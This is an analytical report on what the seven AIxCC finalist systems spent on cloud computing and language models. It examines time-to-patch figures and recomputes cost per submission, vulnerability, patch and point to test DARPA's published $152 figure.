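Twenty percent of the window is about 72 minutes in a delta scan and 145 minutes in a full scan. Even if every scoring patch had come from a delta scan, the average would have been about 72 minutes, well above DARPA's 45. The real average was probably higher, because 33 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities were in full scans. If the scoring patches were split between the two scan types in the same proportion, the average would be about 110 minutes (derived).

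DARPA's figure is therefore almost certainly not the time from a project's opening to a scoring patch. It may be measured from when a system found the crash, or it may cover only the fastest patch for each vulnerability. Either would be a reasonable statistic, but it wouldn't show how long a maintainer would wait for a fix after handing over the code.

According to lkmidas, when a team submitted duplicates, only the last one scored, so a team's first correct submission may have come earlier than it appears in the table. This probably happened to Lacrosse, which sent more than 1,200 PoVs for a single vulnerability. The one that scored came later in the window than the team's patch for the same flaw.

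Some delays were deliberate. Shellphish waited at least an hour before submitting patches so it could choose a small set that covered all its PoVs. 42-b3yond-6ug recalculated its set of patches every hour. Fuzzing Brain held patches without a PoV until halfway through the window, which may be why its patches came so much later on average than its PoVs. Its PoVs came on average 4% of the way through the window, or about 15 minutes into a delta scan, which is consistent with the team's account that most successes came within 20 minutes.

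The fastest scores came much sooner than any of these averages. Carney gave Fuzzing Brain an award for scoring less than five minutes into a task, and Trail of Bits reports that Buttercup also scored in under five minutes.

The comparison with the semifinal is also weaker than it looks. The semifinal average excludes any patch that would have taken longer than the four-hour limit. The systems had far less money then, and together they patched only 15 vulnerabilities. The fall from two hours to 45 minutes is consistent with better systems, but more machines or a different mix of flaws may explain some of it.

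### How Team Atlanta divided its machines

Team Atlanta published the most detailed account of how a system spent its budget on machines. Kim and colleagues describe two groups of Azure machines used by the team's system, Atlantis. One group ran services for the whole system, including the proxy for model calls. Atlantis rented the other group for particular projects, with a separate manager program for each project.

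When a project arrived, its manager worked through these steps:

1. It compiled the code and counted the harnesses, because the number of harnesses affected how many machines it would rent.
2. It calculated the project's equal share of the remaining money. After the 20% reserved for overhead, the projects had $68,000 of Azure money between them (derived).
3. It rented a fixed set of eight machines. Three had 64 cores each and handled management, SARIF assessment and shared tools. Five had 32 cores each, and each ran one patching agent.
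4. It worked out how many more cores the project could afford until its deadline, and split them equally between Multilang and the module for the project's language.
5. It chose machines for fuzzing. The C module could have up to 15, however many harnesses there were. For Multilang and the Java module, the manager divided the money by the number of harnesses and picked machine sizes to fit.
6. It issued each module its capped key for model calls and later returned any unused money to the pool.

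The fixed machines alone came to 3 × 64 + 5 × 32 = 352 cores (derived).

#### The planning figures

Team Atlanta expected to have about 1,500 cores for each full scan and 3,000 for each delta scan. Both come to the same amount of computing:

- Full scan: 1,500 cores × 12 hours = 18,000 core-hours
- Delta scan: 3,000 cores × 6 hours = 18,000 core-hours

The plan therefore gave both types of project the same amount of computing, but delta scans would use it in half the time. This also suited the scoring rule, because points decayed twice as fast in a six-hour window.

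Dividing $68,000 by the 55 projects in the team's count gives $1,236 per project for computing, or about 7 cents per core-hour under the plan (derived). After $500 is reserved for SARIF assessments, the remaining $49,500 for language models comes to $900 per project. Patching would get $225 of that, and each of the two bug-finding modules $337.50 (all derived).

Projects with more harnesses had fewer cores for each one. If the 1,500 cores for a full scan include the 352 fixed ones, 1,148 remain, and Multilang would get half of them, or 574. All 574 could work on dav1d's single harness, while an even split across nDPI's 55 harnesses would give each about ten (derived).

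Passing unused money on to later projects had little effect early in the round. If the first of 55 projects left $400 of its share unspent, each of the other 54 would gain about $7 (derived). The same $400 saved with two projects left would add $200 to each. If the system budgeted for 55 projects and only 53 arrived, the money held back for the other two would have gone unspent. This could account for at least $2,500 of the $11,100 in Azure money that the team left unspent (derived).

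Azure's limit on how many machines Team Atlanta could rent was unlikely to matter. The team had a quota of 57,500 cores for its project machines, and eight delta scans at once would have needed 8 × 3,000 = 24,000. Money was the tighter constraint, since at 7 cents per core-hour the full quota would have used up the $68,000 in about 17 hours (derived).

Kim and colleagues do not report how many core-hours the system used, but the bill allows a rough estimate. The team spent $73,900 on Azure. If overhead cost the full $17,000 planned, $56,900 went to projects. If overhead fell in proportion to the shorter round, it cost about $10,100, leaving $63,800 for projects. If the planned price held, these sums would have bought between 830,000 and 930,000 core-hours, equivalent to roughly 6,000 cores running throughout the round (derived).

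#### What the plan could not buy

Some of this computing went to preparing builds. The C module alone prepared them in seven ways for its fuzzers and other tools. Building them one after another would have delayed the start of fuzzing, so the system spread the builds across all its machines.

Large projects also made it harder to meet the time limits within a window. Atlantis allowed 30 minutes to patch each vulnerability because it might have dozens to handle at once. Zhang and colleagues found that one of Atlantis's patching agents could fix a particular Wireshark vulnerability in the laboratory, but that in the competition the build took up most of the 30 minutes. The build took 459 seconds on their 128-core test server. On a 32-core machine it could take up to four times as long, or about 31 minutes, if build time scaled fully with the number of cores (derived). Renting more machines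 for fuzzing would not have shortened the build.

### Parallel fuzzers and parallel model agents

Descriptions of the systems often use "agent" for two kinds of program. A fuzzing agent runs a fuzzer on rented processor cores, and doubling the number of agents roughly doubles the Azure cost per hour. A language-model agent spends much of its time waiting for replies from a company's servers and needs few cores while it waits, but every query costs money and counts toward the provider's rate limits.

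Fuzzers and model agents also benefit differently from running in parallel. Parallel fuzzers test more inputs per minute, and most systems had them share useful inputs so each could build on the others' progress. Parallel model agents try different approaches to a problem, which helps because a single attempt often fails. A model agent still needs ordinary machines to test a PoV or rebuild a patched project, so it competes with fuzzers for the same cores.

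Zhang and colleagues report that all seven teams ran fuzzers in parallel and that every team except Fuzzing Brain synchronized the fuzzers' inputs. The accounts give much less detail about how many machines each team used.

| Team | Machines | Fuzzing in parallel | Model work in parallel | Missing from these accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 1,500 cores per full scan, 3,000 per delta scan (planned) | Up to 15 machines for the C module, plus others chosen by harness | Five machines for patching agents on each project | Core-hours used |
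| Trail of Bits | No figure | Hundreds of fuzzers | No figure | Number and size of machines |
| Theori | Fixed set for builds and fuzzing | No figure | Three models on each PoV | Number and size of machines |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | About 100 virtual machines | One fuzzing program per worker | Many strategies per worker | Size of machines, number of agents at once |
| Shellphish | Components launched on demand | No figure | No figure | Number and size of machines |
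| 42-b3yond-6ug | 32-core machines, number varying with load | Largest part of the system | Several patching agents, each on one crash report | Number of machines |
| Lacrosse | No figure | 300–500 fuzzing agents | Several models at once or as fallbacks | Number and size of machines |

The figure for Lacrosse comes from Trail of Bits, which described it as similar to its own scale. Trail of Bits called its descriptions of rivals a "best guess", so this figure is less certain than what the company says about itself. Lacrosse's Azure bill of $7,100 would cover 500 agents if each used one core for the whole round. They would need about 71,000 core-hours, or $4,900 at Team Atlanta's planning price (derived).

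Trail of Bits also credited Fuzzing Brain with "thousands of concurrent agents". These were language-model agents, so the number is consistent with the team's own figure of about 100 virtual machines. At about 20 strategies per worker, 100 workers would have around 2,000 to try, though the team may not have run them all at once. The recorded queries suggest much less activity, since 122,900 over the round is about 14 per minute, compared with 81 for Team Atlanta (both rates derived). However, Fuzzing Brain's logs were probably incomplete, and most of its queries may have come in bursts when projects opened.

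Fuzzing Brain's Azure bill is easier to match to its machines. The $63,200 bill, spread over 100 machines for 142.7 hours, comes to $4.43 per machine-hour. At Team Atlanta's planning price, that would rent about 64 cores (derived). If some machines ran for only part of the round, the machines were probably larger or more expensive than this.

#### Scaling with the load

42-b3yond-6ug's system ran a fixed number of copies of each component until after the second exhibition round. It could then add copies as projects arrived and remove them afterward, and could also run more threads within each 32-core machine. At 7 cents per core-hour, its $38,700 bill would cover an average of about 120 such machines throughout the round (derived). This is an upper estimate because it assumes that none of the money went to storage or other services.

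lkmidas's account also shows why more fuzzers did not automatically produce more results. In the first exhibition round, the team's fuzzers generated so many inputs that simply compressing and unpacking them took too long, and the fuzzers stopped partway through. They also produced crashes faster than the system could check them. The team had to add a component to discard redundant inputs and run many more copies of its crash checker. Part of its fleet in the scored round was therefore there to keep up with the fuzzers.

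For model agents, the corresponding bottleneck was the rate limit. Team Atlanta rationed its tokens per minute as follows:

| Module | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Multilang | 1,125,000 | 300,000 |
| C | 375,000 | 750,000 |
| Java | 375,000 | 750,000 |
| Patching | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Total (derived) | 2,175,000 | 2,100,000 |
| Provider's limit | 1,775,000 | 1,050,000 |

The module limits add up to 23% more than the provider's limit for Sonnet 4 and twice its limit for Opus 4 (derived). This let a busy module use capacity that others didn't need, but modules could still slow each other down if several were busy at once, which was most likely when C and Java projects were open together.

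### Systems that stopped early

Three of the seven systems scored little or nothing in the later part of the round. Zhang and colleagues found that Trail of Bits' score leveled off after phase 3 and Theori's after phase 4. Lacrosse scored only in the early phases. Team Atlanta scored in all seven phases.

The best explanation for the trouble at Trail of Bits and Theori is a Wireshark project in phase 3 that needed about 1 terabyte of disk space. Its compiled files came to 20.9 GB for all 47 harnesses. The 1 terabyte figure makes sense if a system kept a full copy of these files for every harness, since 47 × 20.9 GB = 982 GB (derived). Doing so could fill the system's disks and crash it, and sharing one copy would have taken far less space.

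Theori's system may also have failed to clean up finished work, which would have left less capacity for Wireshark. Its logs show model activity on phase 1 projects during phase 3, after those projects should have closed.

Zhang and colleagues present these causes as hypotheses. Each system consisted of many programs running on many machines, and the teams chose which logs to send to the organizers. The cause of Lacrosse's failure is more certain, because the team itself traced the failure to its scheduler running out of memory.

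Outages could also affect a single project while the rest of the system worked normally. On the two POI projects, Team Atlanta's logs contain only the regular signals that show a program is still running. Counting all the time the system was switched on as working time would have included those hours, even though no useful work was being done on either project.

The round lasted 142.7 hours, which therefore overstates how long several systems were working. Trail of Bits' total spending of $39,600 comes to $278 per hour over the whole round (derived). If Buttercup did all its useful work in the first half, the cost per working hour was twice that. The correct figure is unknown because Zhang and colleagues' phases may differ in length and a score that has leveled off doesn't show exactly when a system failed.

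It is also unclear how much the teams paid for machines after their systems had stopped working. A system that added and removed machines automatically might have released them, or it might have crashed in a way that left it unable to. Theori's fixed machines would have kept costing money until something shut them down. Azure's hourly billing records would show how much each team paid after its system stopped, but the published figures give only one total per team.

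## What DARPA's figure of $152 per task measures

DARPA's best-known cost figure from the final is $152, and it has described the unit in three ways. At the award ceremony, Carney showed a slide headed "cost per task success" and defined a success as a PoV, a patch, a SARIF assessment or a bundle. DARPA's press release that day twice gave the figure as about $152 "per competition task", without the word "success". Six weeks later, on DARPA's podcast, Fisher put it at "$152 per successful task".

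Only Carney's slide defines "task". By that definition, $152 is the average cost of a successful submission. There were four kinds of submission, and some took far more work than others.

The organizers also called the challenge projects "tasks", as curl's maintainer mentions on daniel.haxx.se, and the press release uses "challenge tasks" in this sense. A reader who knew that usage could take $152 to be the cost of running one system on one project. That cost was $359,000 / (7 × 53) = $968 on average (derived), more than six times as much.

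### How $152 became the price of a fix

Some news coverage changed the unit from tasks to fixes. Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* put "$152 Per Fix" in a heading, although the text below it gives $152 as the cost of a task. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws* cited Carney as saying that finding and patching a vulnerability cost $152 on average.

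The second version is a paraphrase, so Carney may have put it that way himself or the reporter may have shortened what he said. The article is weak evidence of his exact words, because it also says the systems found 59% of the planted vulnerabilities and patched 43%, while his slides gave 77% and 61%. The systems patched 43 vulnerabilities, which may be where the article's 43% came from. Fisher's podcast remark shows how easily the units can be confused, since she gave the $152 right after the average time to patch a vulnerability.

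Other outlets stayed closer to DARPA's wording. Nextgov's *DARPA unveils winners of AI challenge to boost critical infrastructure cybersecurity* gave a cost per successfully completed task, and Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble* gave a cost per competition task. Semiconductor Engineering's *AIxCC 2025* described a task as producing a PoV, producing a patch, or bundling and validating them. It compared the $152 with the labor cost of fixing a whole vulnerability, which is a different unit.

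DARPA's figure does not give the price of a fix or of finding and patching a vulnerability, because either reading would account for only a small part of the $359,000 that the teams spent. The 99 correct patches that the seven systems submitted would have cost 99 × $152 = $15,048, or 4% of the total. Finding and fixing the 43 planted vulnerabilities that the systems patched would have cost 43 × $152 = $6,536, or less than 2% (all derived).

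### How many successes the figure implies

If DARPA divided the total spend by the number of successes, the number was

$359,000 / $152 = 2,362 (derived).

Both inputs are rounded, so anything from about 2,350 to 2,373 would fit.

The competition database contains far fewer. The table gives each team's correct submissions, excluding duplicates, calculated from the counts and accuracy rates in Zhang and colleagues. The last column divides each team's spending by its number of correct submissions.

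| Team | PoVs | Patches | SARIF assessments | Bundles | All correct submissions (derived) | Spend per correct submission (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 43 | 31 | 6 | 35 | 115 | $898 |
| Trail of Bits | 28 | 19 | 1 | 19 | 67 | $591 |
| Theori | 34 | 20 | 5 | 17 | 76 | $418 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 28 | 14 | 7 | 8 | 57 | $1,323 |
| Shellphish | 28 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 55 | $1,051 |
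| 42-b3yond-6ug | 41 | 3 | 10 | 4 | 58 | $686 |
| Lacrosse | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | $2,600 |
| All seven | 203 | 99 | 38 | 91 | 431 | $825 |

DARPA's slightly higher spending total gives an average of $359,000 / 431 = $833 per correct submission, about 5.5 times the published figure. Theori had the lowest cost per correct submission, at $418, so no average of the seven teams' costs could be as low as $152 with these counts.

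The SARIF column needed a small correction because, for three teams, the listed accuracy doesn't give a whole number of correct assessments. Theori, for example, has seven counted assessments and an accuracy of 62.5%, which matches five correct out of eight but no whole number out of seven. Theori's score of 4.97 supports five, since a correct assessment earned at most one point. The same check gives seven correct assessments for Fuzzing Brain and nine for Shellphish.

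Carney's scoreboard shows the percentage of each team's submissions that were correct, which can be used to check the totals. Team Atlanta's 91.27% fits 115 correct out of 126, Trail of Bits' 89.33% fits 67 out of 75, and 42-b3yond-6ug's 89.23% fits 58 out of 65. The other four percentages also fit the totals in the table, although Theori's 44.44% is four-ninths and would fit many other counts. The number of correct submissions appears to be sound, but the total number doesn't always match the study's (126 for Team Atlanta, for example, against the study's 124), probably because the scoreboard treated some incorrect submissions differently.

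### Where the other successes may have come from

DARPA did not give the number of successes on the slides, in the release or in the podcast, so any explanation of the gap is an inference. The organizers' full submission records should settle the question, but in March 2026 AIxCC's *Data Explorer* was still a placeholder page, to remain so until vulnerability disclosures ended.

One way to test the possibilities is to divide the $359,000 by different counts.

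| What is counted | Number (derived) | Cost of each (derived) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct PoVs and patches only | 302 | $1,189 |
| Correct submissions of all four kinds | 431 | $833 |
| All counted submissions, correct or not | 590 | $608 |
| Correct submissions, with the contents of each correct bundle counted again | 623 | $576 |
| Correct submissions plus Lacrosse's duplicate PoVs | about 1,630 | $220 |
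| Number implied by DARPA's figure | 2,362 | $152 |

Treating errors as successes or counting the contents of bundles twice closes little of the gap. Duplicate PoVs are the only known group of submissions large enough to explain most of it.

#### Duplicate PoVs

A duplicate PoV is an input that triggers a vulnerability for which the team has already submitted a PoV. A fuzzer that has found one crashing input can often find hundreds more for the same flaw. Duplicates did not count against accuracy, so teams had little reason to hold back a PoV that might be new. The organizers' software could have recorded each duplicate as a successful test even though it earned no extra points.

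Lacrosse's method for removing duplicates probably contributed to its 1,200 or more PoVs for a single vulnerability. According to Zhang and colleagues, Lacrosse compared hashes, which are short codes computed from each PoV's contents. Changing a single byte produces a different hash, so two nearly identical PoVs would have counted as separate findings. The other teams compared features of the crash itself, such as the chain of function calls that led to it, and two of them also used a language model to group similar crashes.

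Carney's awards are further, though weak, evidence. He gave Lacrosse one for "PoV success >95%", although only one of the team's PoVs counted toward its score. The award makes more sense if DARPA was looking at all 1,200 or so of them, most of which had passed. But one success out of one is also above 95%, and Shellphish received a similar award for patches with a record of 11 out of 11.

Adding Lacrosse's duplicates brings the total to about 1,630, which leaves about 730 successes unexplained. If these were also duplicate PoVs, the other six teams would have sent about 3.6 duplicates for each of their 202 correct PoVs (derived). That is plausible, because one flaw can crash a program in several places and so look like several flaws. Duplicate patches probably explain less of the gap, because four teams calculated the smallest set of patches that would cover their known PoVs to avoid sending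 unnecessary ones.

If this explanation is right, Lacrosse produced about half of all the successes with about 2% of the money. Each of its successes would have cost about $6.50, while the other six teams would have averaged

($359,000 − $7,800) / (2,362 − 1,202) = $303 (derived).

In that case, a system that kept resending one finding roughly halved DARPA's published average.

#### A smaller sum of money

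DARPA may instead have divided only the $82,000 spent on language models, which would imply 539 successes ($82,000 / $152, derived). That is much closer to the 431 in the database, though still 108 higher.

This reading fits DARPA's wording less well. DARPA wrote in its release that teams "spent about $152 per competition task" and didn't indicate that the figure left out cloud computing, the larger part of the bill. This reading would also mean that DARPA excluded Lacrosse's duplicates, since including them would lower the model cost to about $50 per success ($82,000 / 1,630, derived). Duplicate PoVs are the more likely explanation, but the evidence doesn't rule this one out.

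Until DARPA releases its count, $833 is the better figure for the cost of a success, because it is based on a count from the competition database and includes spending on both cloud computing and language models.

### Why a success is not a vulnerability

Even an accurate cost per success could understate the cost of dealing with a vulnerability, because DARPA's definition can count several successes for one flaw. A system that submits a PoV for a flaw, writes a correct patch and links the two in a bundle has three successes. If the organizers had also sent a correct SARIF warning about that flaw, confirming it would make four. At $833 each, three successes come to about $2,500 and four to about $3,300 (derived).

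Of the 91 correct bundles, 90 contained a patch. There were 99 correct patches in all, so nearly every one probably led to a third success through a bundle.

The count also combines the successes of seven systems, which often found the same flaws. Together they found 54 planted vulnerabilities and, by the later count, 25 real ones, or 79 in total. Their 203 correct PoVs average about 2.6 per flaw (203 / 79, derived), and their 431 successes of all four kinds average about 5.5 per flaw (431 / 79, derived). A maintainer gains little when a second system proves the same flaw, but each proof lowers the average cost per success.

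Some successes involved no vulnerability. 42-b3yond-6ug judged 10 of the 13 SARIF warnings correctly, but only eight described real vulnerabilities, so at least two of its successes were correct dismissals of false alarms (derived).

One success could also cover several vulnerabilities. The organizers planted five memory errors in shadowsocks-libev, a program for bypassing internet censorship. All five followed the same pattern in one large function that reads JSON, a common data format. Zhang and colleagues found that some systems recognized the pattern and wrote patches that fixed all five together, including flaws for which they had no PoV.

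The average also includes the cost of failure, because the $359,000 covered failed attempts, searches that found nothing and any machines left running after a system had crashed. So neither $152 nor $833 is the price of one more success. Another success might cost a few dollars in model calls on a project with an easy flaw, but no amount of spending would produce another PoV on a project with nothing left to find.

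## Cost per vulnerability, per patch and per point

An average over all successes mixes PoVs, patches, SARIF assessments and bundles. Dividing a team's spending by just one of these gives a price for something a software maintainer might want to buy, and each ratio answers a different question:

- **Spend per vulnerability found** is what a team paid for each flaw it proved, treating its patches and everything else as free extras.
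- **Spend per accepted patch** is what it paid for each working fix. This includes the cost of finding flaws, whether or not the team fixed them.
- **Spend per point** is what it paid for its score, so it depends on how the organizers weighted each kind of submission.
- **Pooled cost per distinct flaw** is what all seven teams together paid for each flaw that at least one of them found or fixed.

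The vulnerability counts below are each team's correct PoVs, without duplicates. Trail of Bits reports 28 vulnerabilities and 19 patches for its own system, which matches the competition database.

| Team | Spend | Vulnerabilities found | Spend per vulnerability (derived) | Accepted patches | Spend per accepted patch (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theori | $31.8K | 34 | $940 | 20 | $1,590 |
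| 42-b3yond-6ug | $39.8K | 41 | $970 | 3 | $13,270 |
| Trail of Bits | $39.6K | 28 | $1,410 | 19 | $2,080 |
| Shellphish | $57.8K | 28 | $2,060 | 11 | $5,250 |
| Team Atlanta | $103.3K | 43 | $2,400 | 31 | $3,330 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | $75.4K | 28 | $2,690 | 14 | $5,390 |
| Lacrosse | $7.8K | 1 | $7,800 | 1 | $7,800 |
| All seven | $355.5K | 203 | $1,750 | 99 | $3,590 |

Theori, for example, spent $31,800 to find 34 vulnerabilities and patch 20, or about $935 per vulnerability and $1,590 per patch. The table rounds to the nearest $10 because the spending figures are rounded to the nearest $100.

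Adding the cost per vulnerability to the cost per patch doesn't give the cost of finding and fixing one flaw, because each figure already includes the team's whole bill. For Team Atlanta, the sum would be $5,730, which counts every dollar twice.

Team Atlanta's published plan allows a rough split. It set aside $12,375 of model credit for patching, along with five 32-core machines on each project. Over the 384 project-hours of scored work, at the planned 7 cents per core-hour, those machines would have cost

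5 × 32 × 384 × $0.07 = $4,300 (derived).

If Team Atlanta spent its whole patching budget, patching cost about $16,700 in total, or $540 per accepted patch. The remaining $86,600 comes to about $2,010 per vulnerability found (all derived). This split leaves out the machines that ran the team's own patching model, but finding vulnerabilities probably still cost the team several times as much as fixing them. No other finalist published a plan detailed enough for the same calculation.

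### Checking the table against DARPA's "Thrifty" award

At the ceremony, Carney gave Theori an award called "Thrifty" for spending the least per vulnerability patched. Theori also has the lowest figure in the table, at $1,590, followed by Trail of Bits at $2,080.

The award implies that DARPA combined cloud and model costs for at least this ratio, because Theori comes first only on the total. Trail of Bits would have won on Azure spending alone, with $974 per patch against Theori's $1,015, and Shellphish would have won on model spending alone, with $264 (all derived). DARPA's use of total spending here makes it a little less likely that its $152 figure left out cloud computing.

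The award is based on the number of vulnerabilities patched, but the table lists patches, and one patch can fix several vulnerabilities. According to Zhang and colleagues, the organizers credited the smallest set of patches that covered everything a team had fixed. A single patch for all five flaws in shadowsocks-libev would therefore count once in the table. If one of Trail of Bits' 19 patches had fixed all five and the others one each, the team would have fixed 23 vulnerabilities at a cost of $1,720 each (derived), still more than Theori's $1,590.

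### Cost per point

Trail of Bits published a cost per point for every team soon after the final. The last column shows the cost per point as recalculated from the spending in the table above and the official scores.

| Team | Score | Published cost per point | Recomputed (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theori | 210.68 | $151 | $151 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.35 | $181 | $181 |
| Team Atlanta | 392.76 | $263 | $263 |
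| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.03 | $379 | $379 |
| Shellphish | 135.89 | $425 | $425 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.70 | $490 | $491 |
| Lacrosse | 9.59 | $751 | $813 |

The published figures are correct except for Lacrosse's. Trail of Bits lists $631 for Lacrosse's models and $7,100 for its cloud computing, but gives the total as $7,200 instead of about $7,700. The published cost of $751 per point uses that wrong total ($7,200 / 9.59). Lacrosse still ranks last on cost per point by a wide margin.

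The one advantage of cost per point over the other ratios is that it credits a team for everything it produced. But the scoring rules that determined the points had little to do with what each kind of work cost. Patches earned Team Atlanta 44% of its points before penalties, while patching took about 16% of its spending by the estimate above (both figures are derived).

The score also fell with slower submissions and with errors. Without its accuracy penalty, Theori would have had 227.00 points at $140 each (derived), for the same spending and correct submissions. Cost per point is a fair way to compare how efficiently the finalists turned money into score, but cost per patch would be more useful to a maintainer who doesn't care whether a patch arrives after one hour or five.

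### Why 42-b3yond-6ug looks both cheap and expensive

42-b3yond-6ug spent almost as little per vulnerability as Theori but more per patch than any other team, mainly because of the submission bug that lost it most of its patch points.

42-b3yond-6ug was very late in building the part of its system that chose and submitted patches. The organizers announced their final rules on duplicates after the third exhibition round, and a team lost accuracy if it sent two patches for the same flaw. According to lkmidas, the team's response included a new component that tested each patch against the crashing inputs for the other bugs the system had found. If two patches each stopped the other's crashes, the system treated the bugs as one and submitted only one patch.

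The team added this code very close to the deadline, and lkmidas, its main tester, called the timing "a nightmare for testing". lkmidas wrote this about 12 hours before the results came out and didn't mention the bug. Zhang and colleagues mention the bug but don't give its exact location, though this late, lightly tested code is the most likely place.

The other six teams had 96 patches accepted for the 162 vulnerabilities they found, or 59%. At that rate, 42-b3yond-6ug would have had about 24 patches at $1,660 each, close to Theori's figure. At Shellphish's lower rate of 39%, it would have had 16 at $2,490 each (all derived). The lower rate is plausible because lkmidas thought 42-b3yond-6ug's patching agent had weaker tools for gathering context than some rivals' agents.

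The cost per point would have changed too. The team's three accepted patches averaged 4.74 points, and bundling a patch with one of its PoVs would have added about 3.23 more. With 21 extra patches, the score would have been

105.03 + 21 × (4.74 + 3.23) = 272 points,

at $146 each, slightly less than Theori paid. With 13 extra patches, it would have been about 209 points at $191 each (all derived).

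The team paid $13,270 for each fix it delivered, but that figure is a poor guide to what its method of patching costs. The $970 per vulnerability found is more informative, and is probably the final's best estimate of the cost of finding flaws mainly by fuzzing. The team spent only $1,100 on models, and even if all of that went to patching, its Azure bill alone comes to $940 per vulnerability found (derived).

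But ordinary fuzzing could find many of those flaws. Zhang and colleagues found that the systems together proved 22 planted vulnerabilities, eight in C and 14 in Java, that parallel fuzzing without language models could not. An average cost per vulnerability gives these the same weight as the easier ones, so a low average may partly reflect which flaws a team found.

### What all seven teams paid together

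The teams found 54 of the planted vulnerabilities and patched 43. Dividing their combined spending by these counts gives

- $355,500 / 54 = $6,580 per planted vulnerability found
- $355,500 / 43 = $8,270 per planted vulnerability patched

(both derived). DARPA's slightly higher spending total would raise each by about 1%.

These pooled figures are higher than almost every team's own. Only Lacrosse paid more than $6,580 per vulnerability found, and only 42-b3yond-6ug paid more than $8,270 per patch. The main reason is that the seven teams searched the same code and often paid to find the same flaws, which the pooled count includes only once.

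The team counts also appear to include real flaws, which the pooled total of 54 excludes. According to FuzzingBrain, the website of All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain, the team's 28 vulnerabilities include six previously unknown ones. Counting only the 22 planted vulnerabilities raises the cost of each from $2,690 to $3,430 (derived).

Adding the real vulnerabilities to the pooled counts brings the cost down, by an amount that depends on whose count is used.

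| Vulnerabilities counted | Found | Cost of each (derived) | Patched | Cost of each (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted only | 54 | $6,580 | 43 | $8,270 |
| Planted, plus real ones reported by DARPA in August 2025 | 72 | $4,940 | 54 | $6,580 |
| Planted, plus real ones counted by Zhang and colleagues | 79 | $4,500 | 55 | $6,460 |
| Planted, plus issues confirmed according to OpenSSF | 81 | $4,390 | no count | |
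| Real only, counted by Zhang and colleagues | 25 | $14,220 | 12 | $29,630 |

Teams often found the same flaws. Together they produced an average of 2.6 correct PoVs for each of the 79 flaws, so at an average of $1,750 per PoV, their combined cost was about $4,500 per flaw. Patches overlapped less, with 99 accepted for 55 flaws, or 1.8 each (all derived).

The last row divides total spending by the number of flaws that were in the code before the organizers changed it. This is closer to the situation of someone scanning ordinary software, but it overstates what such a search would cost. Two-thirds of the scored projects were delta scans, which gave no points for a flaw that already crashed the old version, so much of the spending went to looking for other flaws.

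The pooled figures help show what it cost to run several systems on the same code. Team Atlanta's system found 43 vulnerabilities for $103,300. The other six teams spent $252,200 and added at most 36 more (79 − 43), or at least $7,010 for each addition (all derived), nearly three times Team Atlanta's cost per vulnerability. A well-chosen second system might have added many of those flaws for much less, but working that out would require a list of which team found which flaw.

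### The price of one more vulnerability

All these ratios are average costs, or total spending divided by total output. Someone deciding whether to spend another $1,000 needs the marginal cost, which is the cost of one more result. The two can differ greatly, because a system may find the easy flaws in a project within minutes and then search for hours without finding anything else.

Comparing teams doesn't give the marginal cost of a vulnerability. The differences between teams come from their systems and how reliably they ran, so they don't show what any one system would have found with a larger budget. Compared with Trail of Bits, 42-b3yond-6ug spent $200 more and found 13 more vulnerabilities, which would put the marginal cost at about $15. Fuzzing Brain spent $35,800 more and found the same number as Trail of Bits, while Theori spent $7,800 less and found six more (all figures derived).

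The timing of Fuzzing Brain's results gives a rough idea of how fast returns can fall. Its 28 PoVs came on average about 4% of the way through their windows. If even three of them had come in the second half, those three alone would have pushed the average above 5%:

3 × 50% / 28 = 5.4% (derived).

So at most two vulnerabilities came in the second half. If the team's machines cost the same in both halves, the second half accounted for $31,600 of its $63,200 Azure bill, or at least $15,800 per vulnerability (derived). The late searches would have cost less if the team released machines early or moved them to other projects. Still, each additional vulnerability near the deadline probably cost well above the team's average of $2,690.

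For some flaws, more money would not have helped at all. Zhang and colleagues describe several:

- The one planted flaw in dav1d, an integer overflow, required a particular error detector. Only Trail of Bits' system handled it successfully.
- One flaw in systemd, a program that manages services on Linux, crashed only on the second run of the same input. Systems that tested an input once threw away valid PoVs they had already paid to find.
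- Two flaws in curl required inputs that passed through encryption or similar calculations, which the language models kept getting wrong. No system found either.
- One PDFBox harness exposed six flaws, and a shallow one kept causing timeouts that blocked the way to deeper ones. More fuzzing would mostly have produced more of the same timeouts.

The average also depends on how many flaws there were to find. In Zhang and colleagues' tables, 12 of the 48 scored projects had no planted flaw, although they put the number at eight in their text. The systems still had to search those projects. If the organizers had planted half as many flaws of the same difficulty, the cost per planted flaw found would have roughly doubled, even with the same systems.

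The published data aren't enough to estimate the marginal cost because each team ran its system once, with one budget, and the data include only its total spending. An estimate would require either a record of spending and results over the course of the round, or repeated runs of the same system with different budgets.

A laboratory test gives some idea of the marginal cost of patching alone. Zhang and colleagues tried Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and one of the patching agents from Team Atlanta's system on the 63 planted vulnerabilities. Model calls cost $221.69 for one agent and $119.53 for the other. Claude Code correctly patched 33 vulnerabilities and Team Atlanta's agent patched 31, so each correct patch cost roughly $4 to $7 in model calls (derived), including failed attempts. Between them, the agents fixed nine vulnerabilities that no team had patched in the final.

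That price covers only writing the patch, not finding the flaw, renting machines or checking the result. Checking matters because manual review found that, of the patches that passed every automatic test, 20 of Claude Code's 53 and 26 of the other agent's 57 were wrong.

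## What the published accounts leave out and where they disagree

All the costs so far depend on a few published totals: the sums on Carney's slides, and the team figures that Trail of Bits, Kim and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues published later. The Azure figures agree, but the figures for model spending and query counts do not.

| Item | Team figures added up (derived) | Carney's slides | Slides minus team figures (derived) |
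|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | $276.6K | $277K (derived) | $0.4K |
| Models | $78.8K | $82K | $3.2K |
| Total | $355.5K | $359K | $3.5K |
| Model queries | 2.03M | 1.9M | −0.13M |

Rounding accounts for the difference between the Azure totals but not for the difference between the language model totals. Each team's language model figure is rounded to the nearest $100, so the sum of all seven can be off by at most $350, which puts it at no more than $79,150. Even if DARPA rounded its total up from $81,500, at least $2,350 is unexplained (derived).

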